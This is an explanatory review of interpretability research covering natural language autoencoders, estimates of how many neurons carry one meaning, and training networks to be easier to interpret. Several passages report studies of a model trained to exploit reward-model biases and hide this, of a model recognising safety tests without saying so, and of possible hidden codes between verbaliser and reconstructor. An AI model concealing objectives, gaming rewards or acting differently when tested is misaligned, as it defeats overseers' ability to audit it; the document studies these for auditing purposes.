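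A judge compared the new descriptions with Neuronpedia's for 1,000 features outside the training set. With 12,000 training examples, Gemma 3 27B's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's on 48% of features in layer 16 but only 25% in layer 53. The 1B version's descriptions agreed on 20% in an early layer and 4% in a late one.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with Neuronpedia's descriptions doesn't guarantee correctness, because they come from example texts. A verbaliser that repeats a mistake in a description gets credit for it.

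### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no correct descriptions, because it tests each one by trying to turn it back into the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related one. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the subject model:

- The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a text z of four or five short passages.
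- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It processes z, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

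FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a text about dogs gives the activation (1, 0) and a text about baking gives (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32. Their average is 0.2, so the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

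The verbaliser and reconstructor trained badly when they started as plain copies of the subject model, so the researchers gave both a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

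The main training stage uses reinforcement learning for the verbaliser. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several texts for each activation h. Each text z receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², and training makes texts with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same texts by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to what it was after the warm start. The final FVE was 0.6 to 0.8 for NLAs trained on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

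The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represents "rabbit" before starting the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to Opus 4.6 at the line break after "grab it". The explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and a humorous rhyme.

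To test this, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers took the difference, Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original). They then added Δ to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan.

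This shows that the reconstructor can turn a text edit into a vector that changes the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because steering strongly towards "mouse" might produce that ending whatever the model had planned.

In a second experiment, the edit to the explanations did not name the new answer. Under a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, that the added vector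 works like a new instruction penalising even numbers. The original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

### Tests with known information and a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew some of the information an activation should contain. NLA explanations could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. These results show that explanations become more informative during training, but a language model given the original text would probably have done well on all five tests.

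Information that a model holds but doesn't mention is more useful to researchers. For instance, Opus 4.6 may recognise a safety test without saying so. The researchers took explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. This method flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned being tested. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

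Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern, so the results don't show that the model has a belief about being tested.

The hardest test was an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models (models that score answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the model and had to find the underlying cause of its behavior.

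| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Auditor could find the cause | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No gain, as search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

The NLA didn't significantly raise the number of biases the auditor found. It helped mainly by linking the idea of reward-model bias to behaviours such as adding chocolate.

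The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE only on general text without the fictional documents. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study. Some of its explanations may therefore have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. This makes the result weaker evidence that the verbaliser describes activations accurately, though it may not matter to an auditor, since either source reveals the hidden objective.

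### False details and the right theme

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, which are plausible but false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on activations from text about Korean historical records. The explanation had the right topic but included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok".

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for repeated themes and treating them as hypotheses to test by other methods.

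The same researchers tested whether the reconstructor could identify false claims by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. All these checks concern claims about the input text, and nobody can check a claim about what the model intends in the same way.

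### Whether good reconstruction shows that the text is true

Anthropic's introduction to the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, treats an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. In principle, an NLA can meet this standard with false text. Suppose the verbaliser in the two-vector example writes "baking" for the dog text and "dogs" for the baking text. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it can return both activations perfectly, giving an FVE of 1 even though both descriptions are wrong.

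*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary summaries from Claude and one with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged how many of each verbaliser's claims were true of the text.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
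| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two verbalisers ended with almost equal FVEs, although one made true claims about ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of the ordinary NLA's claims that were true. These percentages may not apply to large models, since the experiment used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used. But the experiment does show that a verbaliser can reach a high FVE with text that is almost entirely false.

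A few true words may account for most of the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in its false summaries, and the last passage of an NLA explanation describes that word. An NLA trained on only this last passage reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

Training does remove some useless text. In another version of the experiment, every warm-start summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. That sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, probably because the explanations had a length limit and it took up space without helping reconstruction.

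### Hidden codes and claims that make no difference

The verbaliser and reconstructor could share a private code hidden in the explanations' style or word choice, as an explainer and simulator could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

Denamganaï independently tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and got a similar result. When another model reworded an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved 2.1% as far as it would if the explanation described a different activation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. But about one rewording in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. The model that did the rewording was closely related to the NLA, so the two may have shared some tendencies.

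An explanation in plain English can still be false. Šekrst and Geld imagine one claiming that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the reconstruction could be just as good without the second claim, or with a false one in its place. The Carthage result suggests that training may eventually remove a claim that adds nothing. It gives no reason to expect the remaining claims to be true, because the reward depends only on how they affect the reconstruction.

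Denamganaï measured how well the reconstructor distinguishes true descriptions from false ones. The test compared reconstructions made from a correct explanation of an activation and from an alternative, and recorded which was closer to the original. The correct explanation produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described a different conversation, but in only 60.2% when the alternative differed by one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The 95% interval for the 60.2% figure is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

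The angles between the vectors suggest why. Changing one claim in an explanation increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly rewording the explanation without changing any claims increased it by 1.78 degrees. Using the explanation of another activation increased it by almost 24 degrees. The error therefore often increases more when a true description is reworded than when one of its claims is made false.

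Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original explanation was true, which weakens this test. Verbalisers often confabulate, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, neither of which would be expected to give a better reconstruction. The activation may also not contain the detail that was changed. A person would probably do no better, however, because the reconstructor had learned to interpret these explanations and the test compared its output with the real activation, which a person never sees. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a similar check, which reverses one claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. It warns that the reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

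### Text that the verbaliser could have guessed

A verbaliser is a full language model, so it can infer far more than an activation contains. If it detects a courtroom scene, it can add a judge and a verdict. A 2026 paper by Li and colleagues found that language models could solve existing tests of verbalisers from the original text alone, and that verbalisers often reported their own knowledge instead of the subject model's. Denamganaï cites a blog post by Audrey Anurin, which concludes that much of an NLA's reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt. Chalnev's version picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the reconstruction cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers did better at identifying properties of the same activations.

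A fairer test is to have the verbaliser report information that isn't in the text. Some researchers use "taboo" models, which are fine-tuned to keep a word secret. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the taboo model's and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models, so a verbaliser can do more than summarise a prompt.

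Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model encodes but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It was usually more accurate when given NLA explanations of a few activations than when given the text itself. Mossing also worked on Anthropic's original NLA paper, so this is not a fully independent test. The extra accuracy could come partly from the verbaliser's training, which may have made the verbaliser better than the original model at drawing such conclusions.

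Their NLAs were worse at explaining why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option 30 times in a row, then marked a wrong one. A judge had to decide from an NLA explanation whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but neither further training nor changes to the method improved them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

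They also found that better reconstruction can come with less useful explanations. After the first 100 steps, the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and the technique used to solve a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Details that matter to an auditor may contribute little to the activation as a whole, so the verbaliser can earn more reward by describing something else.

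One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those the text contradicted. The explanations became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that they became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the model's activations. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so it does not directly discourage false claims about what a model intends.

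## How many neurons in a language model have one main meaning

Researchers train SAEs, transcoders and activation verbalisers largely because they expect a network's own neurons to be too confusing to study directly. If most neurons have one main meaning, some of these tools may be unnecessary. Estimates of the share of neurons with one main meaning range from under 2% to about 90%, but they come from different tests on different networks.

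### Three figures and what they count

The lowest figure comes from OpenAI's 2023 project, in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the start-up Goodfire, wrote in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the project found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That is roughly 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons, at least three times the number whose descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

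Cammarata has since re-examined the same network with current AI tools. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The highest figure is for Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, and it counts poles instead of neurons. Many recent models calculate a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, so it can be strongly negative or strongly positive. A pole is one of these two sides, and each can respond to something different. In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

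| Year | Network | Unit | Condition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | An automated description passes the project's most generous test | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL hasn't changed, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different criterion, or both. The 2023 test was demanding because even a neuron with one clear meaning would fail if either the explainer or the simulator performed poorly.

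The 90% figure also differs from the others in its unit, because it counts each pole of a neuron separately. If each pole had a 90% chance of having one main job, independently of the other, both poles would have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs, one at each pole. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay a solid contribution but pointed out that nobody had measured a like-for-like increase from 1.7% to 90%.

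### Recursive generalisation

Under the superposition hypothesis, one neuron responds to several unrelated features because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Cammarata thinks that most of this sharing has another cause, which he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one meaning during training and then gains new meanings that develop from earlier ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think that "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

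The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, and fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. It also fires on fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

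The two explanations lead to different testable predictions. Under superposition, the meanings that share a neuron should be close to arbitrary, and a smaller network should mix more of them. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the small versions were coarser but did not mix more unrelated meanings. For example, a single neuron in a small network covered many kinds of car, while a large network had separate neurons for particular cars.

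He thinks the late layers of the original InceptionV1 are confusing because of its architecture and weak tools. When he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also retrained the original architecture and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret through training. They spread into neighbouring meanings, as recursive generalisation would predict.

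Superposition also requires that later neurons can read the hidden feature back out. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, and Cammarata and his co-authors took this as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

Some evidence from this network favours SAEs over single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to its early layers, found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. An SAE may usefully separate a neuron's meanings even if they are related.

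Even if every neuron had a single meaning, there would also still be superposition in the residual stream. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He notes that features in superposition across neurons must produce polysemantic neurons, but that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when features lie along directions that don't match individual neurons. By the same logic, if no neuron in a layer were polysemantic, the layer's features would not be in superposition across its neurons. But an MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so if each neuron wrote its own meaning to the stream, those meanings would have to overlap there.

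### How loose the definition is

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

This objection is hard to dismiss because a person who tries hard enough can find some link between almost any two things, and recursive generalisation allows the link to be historical. Knowing that "do it yourself" grew out of "iy" explains why they share a neuron, but a description must still include both to predict when the neuron fires. Cammarata also proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That may be a good way to study the neuron, but it shouldn't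 be counted as having one meaning in a comparison with 2023.

Some of the concepts are also unusual. According to the essay, one neuron tracks a feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out better than an expensive one. If a single meaning can be this elaborate, it is hard to tell whether a neuron has one meaning or two.

Cammarata's best answer is that people often give up too early on finding a neuron's main meaning. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that both also involved "pr". In another case, a tool labeled a Titanic neuron as having unrelated functions, but the neuron was often firing just before the word "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the earlier text.

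He also largely concedes that the share depends on definitions, such as how weak an activation can be and still count, and whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. The Titanic neuron's weaker activations, for example, include other voyages and steam engines. In small sets that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

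Nanda also worries that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have found everything it does. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so checking each neuron alone leaves out almost everything that neurons could do in combination. A higher percentage of clear neurons would help by making the parts of each combination easier to recognise, but it would not solve the problem.

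### The companion paper

Goodfire published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They accept that whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic depends on what one treats as a single concept. Instead of classifying neurons this way, they trace which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and how later ones use its output, then group these small circuits into "modes".

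Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of the causal effect. Grouping inputs by mode is a firmer criterion than grouping them by theme, because two inputs belong together only if the network processes them in a similar way. Researchers must still decide how similar two circuits must be. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for "Tornado". The words share an ending, so researchers could disagree about whether the rare mode is an offshoot or a second meaning. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

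Their ablations partly support ignoring weak activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But an average loss can hide larger damage to rare abilities, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to understand.

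AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested them in three ways.

- A judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- Simulated activations repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating a neuron, in the range where it fires strongly.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

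The second test is the most informative because it checks the description against the neuron's role in the network. The first test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a neuron fires in one passage in 100, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't, only 16% of the passages the judge flags will contain an activation. A description that covered just one of a neuron's meanings would score well on the third test.

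A few days later, the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objected that all such results depend on the choice of text. testingthewaters asked for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, system prompts, and new patterns that a model has to learn from its input. Safety researchers most need explanations in situations like these. The BERT neurons that seemed to have a different meaning in each text source show that the concern is realistic.

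### Independent evidence from outputs and circuits

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found neurons more useful than people had thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output. They did this work as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

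This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both in text about who wrote one of the Gospels and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A count based on the text that activates this neuron would probably give it two meanings, while a count based on its output would give it one.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

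Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the study on which ADAG builds, compared neurons with SAE features as parts of circuits. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form, "like", to "likes". To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated

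faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the average preference for the correct verb and "nothing" means that every component is at its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit removed and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the model without the circuit by 0.2, and ablating everything leaves no preference, the two values are 0.95 and 0.05.

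Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, researchers used the MLP's output, whose axes are as arbitrary as the residual stream's, instead of the neurons' activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they used integrated gradients, which estimates a component's importance by averaging slopes at several points between two inputs. This caused the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which holds parts of the non-linear functions constant and needs only one backward pass, compared with ten in their version of the older method.

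With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences and were about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Two hundred neurons is fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's 458,752. Results from two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

This is good evidence that neurons are practical units for tracing a circuit, at least on simple, templated tasks, but it isn't evidence that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning. The circuit would be just as small if a neuron helped with verb agreement in one sentence and did something unrelated in another.

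### Whether larger models have narrower neurons

Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. But the 2023 project's scores fell sharply as the subject model grew, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no improvement with size in their human tests of image networks.

The two observations about language models could both be right. A neuron for one kind of regret in stories about shopping is narrower than a neuron for the word "shop", but it is much harder for a simulator to predict token by token. A narrow neuron also fires rarely, so a few excerpts may not reveal its meaning. The falling scores therefore show that narrower neurons aren't always easier to explain, but not that neurons become less coherent as models grow. Modern neurons look best when compared with those in a one-layer transformer, where Bricken and colleagues gave the median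 neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, but that comparison involves different raters and rules as well as a different size of model.

### What a comparable count would need

To count the neurons that have one main meaning, researchers first need a fixed criterion. Suppose that, of the 100 texts that activate a neuron most, 80 are about the Titanic, 12 are about other ships and 8 use "boat" as a figure of speech. If a description must fit 75% of the texts, the neuron has one main meaning. If it must fit 90%, the description "the Titanic" fails but "ships" passes. Before looking at any results, researchers would need to decide the threshold, the range of activations, how broad a concept can be, and whether to count neurons or poles.

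They would also need random samples from every layer. These samples would not need to be very large. For a random sample of 500 with a result of 70%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, far smaller than the difference between the published figures.

A description should then predict activations on new text. The V-shape explanation would be more convincing if someone had written it down first, then chosen new pointed and rounded objects and predicted the neuron's response to each. For language models, the new texts should come from several sources and include near misses, such as text about other ships for the Titanic neuron. This would distinguish a feature the examples really share from a link someone invented after seeing them.

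Raters should not know whether the examples came from a neuron or a random direction. In the BERT experiment, people found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. A rater who expects neurons to have one main meaning and has no time limit may find even more patterns. A fair test would mix real neurons with random directions, which Tigges and colleagues also used as a baseline, and give raters the same time for each.

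The last control is a null network, the same model with random weights. A unit in it can fire on one word wherever it appears, and a rater would reasonably give that unit one main meaning. A result of 70% in the trained GPT-2 XL would therefore mean very little if 60% of neurons passed the test in the randomised version, but it would be striking if only 5% did. GPT-2 XL is the best place to begin, because the same blind raters could judge both the 2023 descriptions and the new ones for the same 500 neurons. This would show how much of the rise from 1.7% came from better explanations and how much from a looser definition.

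## Training networks to be easier to interpret

Researchers can also use a measure of interpretability as a training target. The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty is high when the network scores badly on the interpretability measure, and λ sets how much accuracy researchers will give up for a better score. Researchers can instead impose a hard constraint, such as allowing only one weight in 1,000 to be nonzero.

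Training may lower a penalty in an easier way than the researchers intended. For example, it can lower a ReLU network's n-cut just by rescaling the layers. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of interpretability once training has rewarded it, and researchers need a second measure that training did not reward.

### Penalising long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training. In a brain, long connections use more energy and space than short ones. Liu and colleagues gave every artificial neuron a position on a plane and used the penalty

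Σ length × |weight|

summed over all connections, with a similar term for biases. In one set of experiments, neighbouring layers were 0.1 apart and each layer was 2 wide. A connection straight to the next layer had a length of 0.1, while one across the full width had a length of about 2.1 and cost 21 times as much for the same weight. If all the lengths were equal, this would be ordinary L1 regularisation.

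Small changes to the weights can leave two strongly connected neurons at opposite ends of their layers. The method therefore also swaps neurons within a layer whenever this lowers the penalty, moving all their connections with them so that the network still computes the same function.

One network had to learn two formulas, each using a different pair of the four inputs. It split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error on three sets of formulas rose by a factor of 1.3 to 11 but stayed small. The networks were tiny, and each experiment took two hours or less on a laptop processor.

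The evidence that this training makes networks easier to interpret is mostly visual. Liu and colleagues drew each connection with a thickness proportional to its weight, so the networks look sparse partly because the thinnest lines can't be seen. The visible modules may also depend on one another. A network that learned addition modulo 59 formed three modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting. Studying one module alone would not show how the network reaches its answer.

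### Rewarding separate clusters

Researchers can also assign neurons to clusters instead of positions, and penalize weights that connect different clusters. A simple penalty is the share of the total weight that runs between clusters. In the earlier example with two inputs and two outputs, this share is 10%, and training would push it towards zero.

Filan and colleagues had trained MLPs to be more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to CNNs, small transformers that learned modular addition, and language models. They found that the clusters in ordinary pretrained models were highly entangled, and that training with a clusterability loss produced smaller circuits that overlapped less.

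Zhang, reviewing earlier research, reports that CNNs trained for clusterability had smaller circuits for each image class, but their clusters were no more specialised in particular classes. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that modules specialise only when they are almost completely separate.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. They limited the number of non-zero weights directly instead of using a penalty. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so it can't easily combine many unrelated inputs.

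They measured interpretability by circuit size. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The score is the geometric mean of the number of connections across tasks, so circuits of 10 and 1,000 connections would average 100.

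Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation to the end of the string, where that activation determines which mark the model uses to close it.

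Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model decides whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than the small size of a circuit is, because they had not trained the model to make its failures predictable.

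Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size on three tasks in ordinary English. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

Circuit size also depends on what researchers count. Circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers had about three to nine times fewer weights than those in the original model but no fewer activations, because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Counting connections, as OpenAI did, could therefore exaggerate how much simpler a circuit is. This doesn't explain the whole gain from sparse training, since Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks.

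### Letting only a few neurons fire

Weight sparsity limits a neuron's connections. Researchers can instead limit how many neurons are active at once, for example by changing the activation function. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight, a fraction that is larger when the input is large compared with the other neurons' inputs. For two neurons with inputs of 4 and 1, the outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05, so the weaker neuron is almost inactive. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training subject models with different activation functions raised explanation scores.

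Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set an exact limit. In each MLP layer, their model keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero:

output = V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in × input))

V_in and V_out are the layer's input and output weights. The main model has five layers, each with 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight fire on any token. The researchers trained it on short children's stories.

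The researchers scored 100 random neurons from each model by detection, using GPT-4o mini and ten active and ten inactive texts per neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

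The sparse model's score is 43% higher than that of the dense model with the same loss. That percentage understates the difference because guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model is 0.366 above chance, and the dense model is 0.105 above. The comparison with the wide dense model shows that extra neurons alone don't explain the gain. But the test uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts, which makes it hard to detect descriptions that are too broad, and all the models started from the same random seed.

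To match the dense model's loss, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons, which gave it about 21 million MLP weights instead of 2.6 million.

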